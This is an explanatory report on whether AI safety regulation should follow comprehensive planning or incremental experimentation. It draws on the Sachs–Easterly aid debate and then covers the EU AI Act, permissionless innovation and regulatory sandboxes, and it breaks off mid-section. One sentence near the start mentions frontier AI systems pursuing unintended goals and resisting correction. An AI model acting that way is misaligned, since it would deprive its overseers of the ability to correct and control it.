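# Comprehensive planning versus incremental experimentation in AI safety regulation

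## The development-economics dispute between planners and searchers

Comprehensive planning and incremental experimentation are two ways of making policy when nobody knows for certain what will work. A government that plans comprehensively settles its goal and main rules before it acts, while one that experiments takes small, reversible steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. People who want to regulate the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now face this choice. They can pass one law or a linked set of rules that covers most AI uses and risks and fixes the main duties in advance, or they can proceed through trials, narrow rules and frequent revision. Development economists have argued over the same choice since the 1950s, most fiercely in 2005 and 2006, when Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University and William Easterly of New York University debated how rich countries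 should help poor ones.

AI safety regulation is the part of AI law that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some of it covers failures in ordinary products and decisions, such as a car that misreads a junction or diagnostic software that misses a tumour. Some covers misuse, such as using a model to write malware or plan a biological attack. A newer part covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the possibility that such a system pursues goals its developers never intended and resists correction. Lawmakers can ban a use, require tests before release, set security standards for a model's files, or make companies report accidents and admit outside auditors. These duties may fall on the company that builds a model or the one that deploys it. Copyright and competition law are mostly outside the field.

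### Sachs's case for a big push

In *Ending Africa's Poverty Trap* (2004), Sachs, McArthur and colleagues studied thirty-three tropical African countries with 617 million people and an average income of 74 cents a day. Income per head there shrank by about 1.1 percent a year between 1980 and 2000. Sachs and colleagues thought the usual explanation, bad government, was insufficient because these countries grew around 3 percentage points a year more slowly than other developing countries, even after allowing for starting income and the quality of governance. They proposed that the region was in a poverty trap, in which poverty itself prevents growth.

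Their argument starts from a standard growth model. Let k be capital per person (roads, machines, skills), s the share of income that people save, A productivity, n population growth and d the rate at which capital wears out. Output per person is Af(k), and capital per person changes over time by

dk/dt = sAf(k) − (n + d)k

The first term is new saving, and the second is the saving needed to keep capital per person level as the population grows and equipment decays. In the textbook version, a very poor country always grows because the first units of capital are enormously productive. Sachs and colleagues found that implausible. A factory is worth little without electricity, a port and workers who can read, so small additions to k yield almost nothing until k reaches a threshold. Very poor households also spend everything they have on staying alive, which holds s down, and have many children,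 which pushes n up. Even if none of these forces is enough to trap a country on its own, together they can keep saving below the level that population growth and decay require, so that a country that starts under the threshold gets poorer every year.

Sachs and colleagues use a ratio of annual output to capital of one third. At that ratio, a saving rate of 11.1 percent adds 3.7 percent to the capital stock each year. Population growth of 2.3 percent offsets most of that increase, and the remaining 1.4 percent does not cover depreciation.

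The model treats foreign aid as extra saving. Aid must be large enough to turn the balance positive and must last until capital passes the threshold, after which growth sustains itself and the aid can end. Such a programme is called a "big push". A smaller one accomplishes little, however well it is run. Sachs and colleagues compare judging aid by these smaller programmes to sending one fireman to a forest fire and concluding from his failure that firemen are useless. On this view, past aid has a poor record because donors gave too little and aimed it badly, so that record is not evidence against giving more.

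To work out how much more, they worked backwards from the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations targets on poverty, health and schooling for 2015. For three countries, they listed the inputs needed to meet the targets, priced them, and subtracted what households and the government could pay, which left the financing gap. Ghana would need $82.80 per person per year, of which households could cover $10.20 and the government $23.50, leaving $49.10 for donors. In 2001, Ghana received $33 per person in aid for all purposes. For low-income countries generally, a United Nations plan (2005) put the necessary investment at $70 to $80 per person in 2006, rising to $120 to $160 by 2015.

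The programme covered seven areas, including farming, health, education and regional infrastructure, and Sachs wanted to act on all of them at once. Secondary schools would produce the community health workers that clinics needed, and better roads would make fertiliser affordable. Economists call measures complementary when they achieve more together than the sum of what each would achieve alone. When this effect is strong, a trial of one measure alone will understate what that measure could do as part of a package. Sachs later tried the approach in the Millennium Villages, a set of rural African sites, and economists still dispute the results.

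### Easterly's reply

Easterly, who had worked at the World Bank for sixteen years, reached a different diagnosis. *Planners versus Searchers in Foreign Aid* (Easterly, 2006) divides people who try to help the poor into two types. A planner sets a large goal and a full design from the top before acting. A searcher looks for what works by trial, gets feedback from the people affected and answers for the results. Easterly counts Muhammad Yunus, the founder of Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, as a searcher. Yunus first believed that irrigation was the answer to rural poverty, lent farmers his own money for wells, and lost some of it. He kept visiting villages and met a woman who earned two cents on each bamboo stool because a moneylender charged her ruinous interest. He then began making very small loans, although nobody had set microcredit as a target.

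Easterly thinks that aid lacks feedback most of all. A firm learns from customers who stop buying, and a mayor learns from voters. Easterly can usually get a pothole outside his house filled with one phone call. A family in rural Malawi that receives the wrong help has no comparable way to complain, and the taxpayers who fund the help live far away and seldom see what it buys. A project can therefore fail for years without the people who could change it finding out.

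No one is accountable for any single task, either. Easterly lists the agencies working in Bolivia: the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, and the aid ministry of nearly every rich country. When the country fell into economic and political crisis between 1999 and 2005, no single agency was to blame, because they all shared responsibility for everything. Adding goals weakens accountability further because, as Easterly observes, a worker with many bosses can tell each of them that he is busy with another's job. He counted 54 indicators under the Millennium Development Goals and 449 separate interventions in the plan for meeting them.

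Easterly (2006), in *The Big Push Déjà Vu*, a review of Sachs's *The End of Poverty*, also argued that the planners in New York knew too little about local conditions to design the right measures. For example, they had so little data on energy in Cambodia that they based their cost estimates on figures from Bangladesh.

Easterly also denied that the poverty trap existed. Between 1950 and 2001 the poorest fifth of countries multiplied their income by 2.25 and the rest by 2.47, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the years after 1985 fit the theory, and 11 of the 28 poorest countries in 1985 had fallen into the poorest fifth since 1950. When he controlled for corruption and autocracy in that later period, a country's initial poverty no longer predicted slow growth. His results do not flatly contradict the regressions of Sachs and colleagues, who tested whether tropical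 Africa grew more slowly than its governance would predict, while he tested whether poor countries in general did. Sachs and colleagues also measured governance differently, grading each African country against others at its own income level. Easterly objected that a country may be poor because it is corrupt.

Easterly partly accepted the argument that reforms are complementary, agreeing that privatisation can backfire where no law protects property or regulates company managers. But the reformers who took the former Communist countries to market economies had found it impossible to make every complementary change at once. He argued that the real choice was between a big partial reform and a small one, and that the big ones had failed on an equally large scale.

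In *Letters*, a 2005 exchange with Easterly in the Washington Post, Sachs denied that he had proposed central planning. He said poor countries would manage the work themselves, starting in the villages, while the United Nations supplied expertise and coordination. He called the piecemeal alternative "vacuous" and asked whether the world should do vaccinations in one decade, AIDS in the next and clean water in the 2030s. Easterly answered that a piecemeal approach would involve no less money or effort and would move resources towards people who had found something that worked. He asked again how the faraway poor would tell anyone whether they were getting help that worked.

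A year later Sachs, in *How to help the poor*, conceded that searching was necessary to find good practices but argued that plans were necessary to take them to scale. In Zambia, a campaign of less than a week gave away mosquito nets in several rural districts and raised household coverage from 28.9 to 85 percent, while in Malawi subsidised sales raised coverage from 8 to 55 percent between 2000 and 2004. In *Planners & Seekers* (2006), the journalist Joshua Kurlantzick doubted that planners and searchers were so distinct in practice, since most of the fast-growing Asian economies Easterly admired had combined searching with national planning. *The Burden of Planning*, a sympathetic review in The National Interest of Easterly's book *The White Man's Burden*, warned that those who fund experiments must tolerate a fair amount of failure.

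### Popper, Hayek and Lindblom

Easterly took his side's vocabulary from older arguments, above all those of the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper contrasted "piecemeal" social engineering with a "holistic or Utopian" kind that tries to remodel the whole of society from a blueprint. In the passage Easterly quotes, the piecemeal engineer goes step by step and compares the results he expected with the results he got. He also refuses any reform so complex that it becomes "impossible for him to disentangle causes and effects". Popper worried that reformers would not learn from such a reform, because someone who changes twenty things at once cannot tell which of them caused the success or failure.

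The economist Friedrich Hayek had a different worry, about where knowledge is found. He wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) during a long dispute over whether a central authority could run an economy as well as markets do. Many of his opponents assumed that the authority could gather the best experts. Hayek replied that even the best experts would not be enough, because scientific expertise is only part of what a society knows. The rest is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle this week or which supplier is unreliable. This knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot, and Hayek held that society can make full use of it only if it leaves the decisions to them or secures their active cooperation.

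In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) considers what officials can manage with limited time and mental capacity. He imagines an administrator in charge of policy on inflation, who might list every relevant value in order of importance, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it serves them all. Lindblom called this the rational-comprehensive or "root" method. He thought it workable only for very simple problems, since no one can systematically compare so many values on a hard one. Real administrators, he thought, follow a "branch" method of successive limited comparisons. They choose among a few options that differ slightly from present policy, expect to succeed only in part, and return to the problem later. *Incrementalism* (2015), a reassessment in the journal that first published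 the essay, judges that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive analysis has lasted well. It distinguishes this critique from his argument for proceeding by increments, which a reader can still doubt after accepting the critique.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these writers had economies and public administration in mind. The British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem with technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can still change its course easily, but knows too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the harmful effects are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars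 threw up from untarred roads. The commission could have acted easily on the car's larger consequences if it had been able to foresee them.

The dilemma is awkward for both planners and searchers. A planner who legislates early knows roughly what the commission knew, while a searcher who waits for results may get them when it is mostly too late to use them. Collingridge advised decision-makers to favour choices they could easily correct if wrong. Economists call a similar consideration option value, the value of being able to change course once more is known.

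### Breadth and timing

The fight against river blindness (onchocerciasis) shows how easily participants in the aid dispute talked past each other. In 1974 donors began a joint programme against the disease in West Africa, and it almost halted transmission. Easterly lists it among the successes of the piecemeal approach, while Sachs lists it among the successes of bold plans. Both descriptions are fair, because the programme was a plan whose goal donors set at the outset and pursued for decades, but it dealt with only one disease rather than the whole economy.

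Being comprehensive and being planned are therefore separate properties, for AI rules as well as aid programmes. AI rules differ in breadth, which is the range of uses and risks they cover, and in timing, which is whether lawmakers write them before a problem arises or in response to it. Sachs's programme was broad and prepared in advance, while Easterly's searchers usually do something narrow in response to what they find. Rules can also be broad and written in response to a problem, or narrow and written in advance, and AI law has examples of all four combinations.

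The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broad and was prepared in advance. It bans some uses of AI and places heavy duties on many others, from hiring software to medical devices. Legislators set most of those duties years before companies had to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 was also prepared in advance, but it is narrower. It covers developers of frontier models and catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, and the legislature passed it before any AI system had caused such an incident.

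In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. The ruling was narrow, and it came weeks after automated calls imitating President Biden's voice had urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from a primary election. Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 was also a response to events, the sudden spread of chatbots after the release of ChatGPT eleven months earlier, but it was very broad, with instructions on frontier-model testing, biological security, civil rights, employment and immigration. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

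A government that prepares a rule early can still change it later. Lawmakers can attach a review date, or write what this report calls a prepared rule, a duty or power that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Development scholars also have methods for revising as they go, such as problem-driven iterative adaptation. A single statute can both plan ahead and respond to events. The AI Act is Europe's best-known attempt to plan ahead, but the European Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for the models behind chatbots to its version in 2023, in response to the arrival of ChatGPT.

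## The case for one comprehensive framework

The European Union has gone furthest towards a comprehensive framework for AI. *Regulating AI in Europe* (Edwards, 2022), an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, called the European Commission's 2021 proposal the world's first comprehensive attempt to regulate AI and set out four problems with it.

For years European policymakers saw little need for such a law. They regarded AI as beneficial or at least benign, according to *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter on the Act's origins. Public anxiety grew after 2015, especially over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy allegedly used targeted political advertising to manipulate voters. Policymakers then turned from voluntary ethics codes to binding law, and in October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation.

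The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared several ways of regulating AI. The main ones were a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for particular sectors and problems, one law for high-risk AI in every sector, and one law for all AI. The Commission chose the law for high-risk AI and added voluntary codes for other AI. Its assessment is the fullest statement of the case for a broad framework, but it consists of forecasts, and the Commission was evaluating its own preferred option.

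### How the AI Act works

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) takes its method from European product-safety law. Under that law, the maker of a toy or a lift shows that the product meets safety requirements, attaches the CE mark, and may then sell it in every member state. The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. It places lighter ones on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. How heavy the duties are depends mainly on what the system is for.

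The Act bans eight practices, including manipulating people into decisions that cause significant harm, building facial-recognition databases by scraping the internet, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person, and normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

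High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. The others are used for purposes listed in an annex to the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. For most other AI systems, the Act requires little beyond disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

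Suppose a company wants to sell supermarkets software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. It first has to check the Act's bans. If the software also inferred candidates' emotions from their faces in video interviews, it could fall under the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. Ranking alone is legal, but the Act's annexed list of high-risk systems includes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. However, no system that profiles people qualifies for the exemption, and ranking candidates by how well they are likely to do a job is profiling, so the tool is high-risk.

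The company must now build the tool to the Act's requirements. The company has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep reviewing them for as long as the tool is in use. The training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. It may process sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to find and correct those biases if no other data will do. The tool must log its own operation. Its instructions must give its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A recruiter must be able to override it.

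The statute requires a hiring tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the detail to technical standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write common specifications that have the same effect.

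The next step is the conformity assessment, the formal check against the requirements. An outside certifier, called a notified body, generally assesses medical devices, but the company with the hiring tool does its own assessment. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database, after which it may sell the tool throughout the EU. If it later modifies the tool substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

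A supermarket that buys the tool must assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it rejects an applicant based on the ranking, the applicant can demand an explanation of the tool's role and complain to a public authority. The 2021 proposal contained neither right. European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other civil-society organisations asked for rights and redress for affected people in a joint statement that November.

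After the sale, national market surveillance authorities monitor the tool. The provider must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning of them. Authorities can inspect the documentation and training data, and the source code if those prove insufficient. They can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool, and can act against a tool that meets every requirement but still endangers people. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the limits are €35 million and 7 percent. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

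The company may well have built its tool on another firm's language model, and the Act sets separate duties for the providers of such general-purpose models. These providers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its limits and meet their own obligations. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

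Providers of models with "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, have further duties. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office. Until technical standards exist, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

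### Protecting people before harm occurs

Job applicants can already sue an employer whose hiring tool discriminates against them, but few will, because they seldom know how the software scored them or anyone else. The same tool may also be screening applicants for dozens of other firms. The European Commission argued that a check before sale would push providers to design their tools to reduce such risks, because they could not sell them otherwise. It also expected the resulting paperwork to help people enforce their rights in court later.

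The Commission accepted that this protection might prevent some business activity. It gave the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its maker did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. In that case, the Commission wrote, the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost economic activity. It thought such cases very unlikely because the extra costs were limited and the European market was large.

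How well the check protects applicants depends on who does it. In the same document, the Commission judged that outside certifiers would protect fundamental rights more effectively than internal checks. Yet the Act lets providers assess their own hiring tools, and nearly everything else on the annexed list. The Commission can later require outside assessment if self-assessment works badly and enough certifiers are available. Until then, the main protection before sale is the company's diligence, backed by the threat of a fine if an authority later finds a problem.

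The argument is also stronger for some harms than for others. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. They prioritize a prompt response where harms are frequent and spread quickly, and recommend monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly. A hiring tool is hard to classify this way because an employer can switch it off in a day, but the people it wrongly rejected will not get those jobs back.

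### One rulebook for firms and states

Some member states were already exploring their own AI rules when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The European Union gives this as a main reason for the Act, since companies facing different national rules would have to redesign or recertify a product for each country. The Commission thought a voluntary label would not prevent national rules from diverging, because governments that found it too weak would legislate anyway. With one list of high-risk uses, companies would know which of their products the law covered and what it required.

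Many companies wanted one comprehensive framework. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a federation of technology companies, welcomed the proposal. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, the political scientist Schiff (2026) notes that industry has repeatedly asked for clear definitions and harmonised rules, although some of its lobbyists have also attacked AI bills as premature and vague.

The Act defines which products it covers more clearly than what they must achieve. A provider has to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but its lawyers cannot tell from the statute how much risk is acceptable. Much of the certainty therefore has to come from the standards, which were unfinished when the Act became law. The European Commission conceded that legal certainty would not be absolute while the technology was changing so quickly.

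A single rulebook also stops member states from using weaker rules to attract AI companies. A provider that sells in the Union has the same duties whether it is based in Dublin, Warsaw or San Francisco. But member states still enforce most of the Act, and they can undercut each other by enforcing it weakly. The Commission estimated that supervision would take 1 to 25 full-time staff per country. It noted that data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small countries and 150 to 250 in large ones. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so member states cannot undercut each other there.

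Uniform rules restrain strict governments as well as lax ones. The Act forbids member states to restrict AI systems further unless it explicitly allows them to, as it does for laws that protect workers and for limits on remote biometric identification. Someone who shares Easterly's outlook would see this as a loss, because twenty-seven countries could otherwise try different rules and compare the results. Schiff describes a similar trade-off, in which central regimes can lower costs and make coordination easier, while decentralised ones may be less vulnerable to a single failure or to capture by the industry they regulate.

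### A law that binds

Most governments first responded to AI with ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The European Union chose binding rules instead, as the legal scholar Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. A company can abandon a voluntary code when a competitor gains an advantage by ignoring it, and the companies most likely to cause harm may never sign. A statute applies to all of them and carries fines.

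A comprehensive framework also constrains later governments. A new president can revoke an executive order alone, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. To change the duties in the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it. The Act also lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list only if the use no longer poses significant risks and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection.

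The Act has constrained Europe's legislators less than this suggests. It entered into force in August 2024, and less than two years later the same institutions passed the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed many of the Act's duties before companies had to comply with them. Reversing a statute is slower and more public than withdrawing guidance, but a majority that has changed its mind can still do it.

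### Gaps between narrow rules

The European Commission conceded that rules written for one use at a time would probably protect people better in the cases they covered, because legislators could tailor each duty to the use. It objected that such rules would leave everyone else unprotected. Sectoral laws also tend to deal more with physical safety than with rights, and a product that falls under several of them may face regulators with different demands.

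Narrow rules have trouble with long supply chains. If a hiring tool discriminates, the cause may lie with the supermarket that used it and ignored the instructions, the company that built it or the developer of the underlying model. Employment law covers the supermarket but usually not the other two. The Commission argued that sectoral laws could not assign duties along the whole chain, whereas the Act gives duties to each party and requires them to pass information along. Law scholars at the University of Aberdeen welcomed the Commission's "horizontal" approach, meaning one set of rules for all sectors, and its basis in existing product-safety law. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly argue that frontier AI risks now spread across platforms and borders, so they want countries to join up their separate efforts on testing, verification and incident reporting.

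The AI Act covers far more than a sectoral law would, but it still has gaps at the edges of its categories. It does not apply to military systems. For cars, aircraft, trains and ships, it mostly just requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing rules for those sectors. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers would normally fall outside the eight high-risk areas, so it would be subject to the disclosure duties and the ban on harmful manipulation, but not to the testing and documentation required for a hiring tool. The Commission also meant the Act to be one of three linked initiatives, alongside new liability rules and revised product-safety laws, but in 2025 it withdrew the AI liability directive it had proposed in 2022.

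### Guessing the technology

The main objection to a comprehensive framework is that legislators have to guess what the technology will look like when the law takes effect. Before the Commission made its proposal, it appointed a group of 52 experts, more than 350 organisations tried out the group's checklist for trustworthy AI, and more than 1,250 respondents commented on an earlier policy paper. Even so, the proposal made no separate provision for general-purpose models, and Schiff writes that the sudden popularity of generative AI in late 2022 left the EU's policymakers "largely blindsided". According to European Sources Online, the member states' governments settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, which was six days after the release of ChatGPT. Consultation can gather much of the scattered knowledge that Hayek described, but few of the people consulted could have described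 ChatGPT in 2021, before it existed.

Supporters reply that legislators do not have to guess correctly, because the law includes ways to update it. The most important is the delegated act, which lets the Commission change specified parts of a statute without a new legislative procedure. It takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to add or remove high-risk uses, change the conditions for exemption, update the required documentation and move the 10²⁵ threshold. Standards bodies can revise the technical detail separately. The Act as adopted also requires the Commission to review the high-risk list and the bans every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

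The threshold is the best evidence for this reply. Any fixed amount of computing power is a crude measure of danger, and developers may learn to train equally capable models with less. The legislators chose a number anyway, but the Commission can correct it in months if it proves wrong. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if an independent scientific panel warns about it.

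The reply is weaker for larger surprises. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list by delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. It cannot add a new area or a new ban this way. European Digital Rights and its co-signatories asked for both powers in their 2021 statement, but the legislators granted neither. The 2021 proposal also limited additions to the listed areas. If it had been law when ChatGPT appeared, the Commission could not have used this power to regulate the underlying model, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use to put on the list. The EU would have needed a new law, and the AI Act took just over three years from proposal to signature.

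## The case for small steps and trials

Supporters of small steps regard surprises such as ChatGPT as normal in AI policy. They argue that if legislators cannot foresee the technology three years ahead, governments should make small commitments and use the results of each to decide the next. Supporters disagree about who should experiment. Advocates of "permissionless innovation" leave it to companies, with few AI-specific rules and courts dealing with any damage. Others, many of them legal scholars, want regulators to experiment too, by imposing rules early, watching how companies respond and adjusting the rules.

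### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for years that people should by default be free to try new technologies and business models. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he contrasts this default with the precautionary principle, under which a government may restrict an innovation until its creators show that it is safe. Under Thierer's default, critics must instead prove harm, with an analysis that also counts the benefits people would lose if the government stopped the product.

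Thierer's main argument is that companies learn from their mistakes, correct their designs, cut their costs and then sell something better, so a rule that blocks the crude first version also blocks the good one that would have followed. He cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who thinks regulation cut this process short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Thierer calls such losses unseen costs, because nobody can point to a product that was never built. This also makes it hard to check how large the losses are.

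He still wants the law to apply. Injured people can sue for negligence or breach of contract, or join a class action, and agencies can recall products and punish deceptive selling. He also supports "soft law", meaning voluntary standards and guidance. His model for this is the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose first draft was meant for responding to new risks as they emerged rather than listing them all in advance.

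These remedies work only if people find out that they have been harmed and who harmed them. Someone injured by a delivery robot knows both, but a wrongly rejected job applicant rarely does, so the company that made the hiring tool may never learn of its mistake. Easterly made the same complaint about aid agencies.

Thierer accepts strict precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He puts autonomous weapons in this class, and perhaps some police profiling, but says the vast majority of AI is nothing like a hand grenade. He wrote this six months before ChatGPT's release. A reader who believes a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon can accept his test and still conclude that developers should need permission to release such a model.

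### Regulation that learns

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of the University of Oxford and Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich reject the advice to wait before regulating AI. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, they compare waiting to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. A government that does nothing still influences how the technology develops. But they think neither side in the dispute over revising the AI Act had grounds for its certainty, since nobody yet knows the long-term effects of relying on AI for advice and decisions.

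They answer that a government has more than one chance, because it can pass a rule, find out what the rule does and change it. They want agencies to gather evidence throughout the life of a rule, and to keep examining and improving their own methods of learning. They admit this is difficult, since political agreement on a rule is hard to win and institutions tend to prefer stability to revision.

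In *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism*, a concept paper from Georgetown University, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2025) propose specific powers for American agencies based on a similar outlook. They note that technology companies already experiment on the public constantly. A platform shows different versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that earns more, or lets software make such adjustments continuously. The users never agreed to take part. Cohen and colleagues would make companies register these experiments, let regulators stop the harmful ones, and require the largest platforms to keep a control group for comparison. Their point complicates Thierer's case, because he describes trial and error mainly from the perspective of the people running the trials.

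They also want regulators to copy the method. An agency that wants to slow the spread of harmful messages on a social network, for example, could limit how many times users may repost a message, measure the effect, and then raise or lower the limit. They call such a rule "tunable" because the agency can change the number without starting a new procedure. A "policy sandbox" would be a supervised trial of such a rule, and would also suit Popper's piecemeal engineer.

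American law currently makes regulatory trials hard to run. When the US Government Accountability Office examined 16 rules, it found that agencies had taken about four years on average to complete them, and nearly fourteen in the slowest case. In 2020 a federal appeals court struck down a programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission would have tested different trading fees. Cohen and colleagues therefore want Congress to authorise experiments expressly, which they call non-negotiable. An agency would have to record the trial's purpose, the parameters it was testing, and how and when it would assess them. It could not hand the experiment to a private contractor or an industry committee.

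Cohen and colleagues, like Thierer, make an exception for grave dangers. They would allow licensing before release where a system threatens public health, public safety or critical infrastructure, and they suggest that large language models might need their own licensing regime. They disagree with Thierer most over everyday products such as hiring tools, recommendation feeds and customer-service chatbots. He would leave these to general law until someone shows a specific problem, whereas Cohen and colleagues would let an agency set a provisional rule while the evidence is still uncertain.

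### Four arguments for going slowly

Regulators often misjudge the main dangers of a new technology at first. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers. Much of the discussion about AI concerns bias and invented facts. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser ask whether these are the most important problems, and how AI's failings compare with those of the human doctors, lawyers and engineers whose advice it replaces. Thierer adds that a precautionary rule can fail to prevent harms that nobody imagined and can forbid things that would have been harmless.

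A defender of the AI Act can answer that it requires providers of high-risk systems to look for the risks themselves, but legislators still had to guess which systems were high-risk. The steam-train example also shows the harm in waiting for experience, since officials who waited would have learned about boilers from explosions that killed people.

Supporters of small steps also argue that small errors are easy to correct. If an agency sets a repost limit too low, it can raise the limit next month, and the platform only has to change one setting. But when a legislature makes thousands of companies build compliance departments, buy certificates and redesign their products for a rule that proves useless, repealing the rule does not recover the money they spent. Companies that have paid may even defend the rule, because it holds back competitors that have not.

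Legislators and agencies are also slow to fix their mistakes. Thierer cites a 2017 Deloitte analysis, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. He takes this as a reason to write fewer rules in advance, but it could equally be a reason to make rules easier to change, as Cohen and colleagues propose. The figures do not show how many of the rules that were never updated needed changing, since some may still work.

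Making rules easy to correct also has drawbacks. *Testbed Europe* (2026), a post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation, which it says makes the regulatory environment less stable. A company that needs two years to develop a medical device may prefer a stable but mediocre rule to a better one that keeps changing. Correcting a rule, however easily, also does nothing for people the old version failed to protect, which matters most when the harm is irreversible.

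Experimenters value differences between places because one country can learn from another's mistakes. They have plenty of variety to study. About thirty jurisdictions have AI sandboxes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, and US state legislators introduced nearly 700 bills touching on AI in 2024. France's data protection authority picks a new theme for its sandbox each year, while Kenya has one sandbox under its communications regulator and another under its capital markets regulator.

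Some who favour permissionless innovation do not welcome this variety. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* presents the spread of state laws as a rejection of Thierer's approach, because broad duties replace targeted laws against specific abuses. President Trump has issued an executive order that seeks to override state AI rules in the name of national competitiveness. Overriding them would spare companies from conflicting duties but end many of the experiments Congress could learn from.

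Regulators learn little from differences between national sandboxes if nobody compares the results, or if companies go where the rules are weakest. The European Parliament Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others and that AI providers might deliberately choose the less stringent sandboxes. On 4 December 2026, the member states' governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in every field, including guidance on collecting and analysing the results. The agreement is a recommendation that member states are invited to apply, according to The Brussels Times article *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

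Early detailed rules may also protect large, established companies. Thierer argues that such rules raise compliance costs and barriers to entry. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Paperwork costing €200,000 for a product would take 20 percent of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns €1 million a year, and 0.02 percent for a company that earns €1 billion.

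However, small companies also suffer from unclear rules. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that start-ups may lack the money to survive a long period of legal uncertainty, and frequent revision of the rules can prolong it. Cohen and colleagues add that large companies benefit from slow procedures because they can afford to flood an agency with comments and then challenge its rule in court. Without regulation, a dominant platform can also tie its services together so tightly that users cannot leave. The argument about incumbents is therefore a stronger case for giving small companies lighter duties than for delaying regulation.

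### How a regulatory sandbox works

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some relief from penalties. Britain opened the first one in 2015, for financial technology. Regulators usually admit four to twenty organisations at a time and supervise them for three months to two years.

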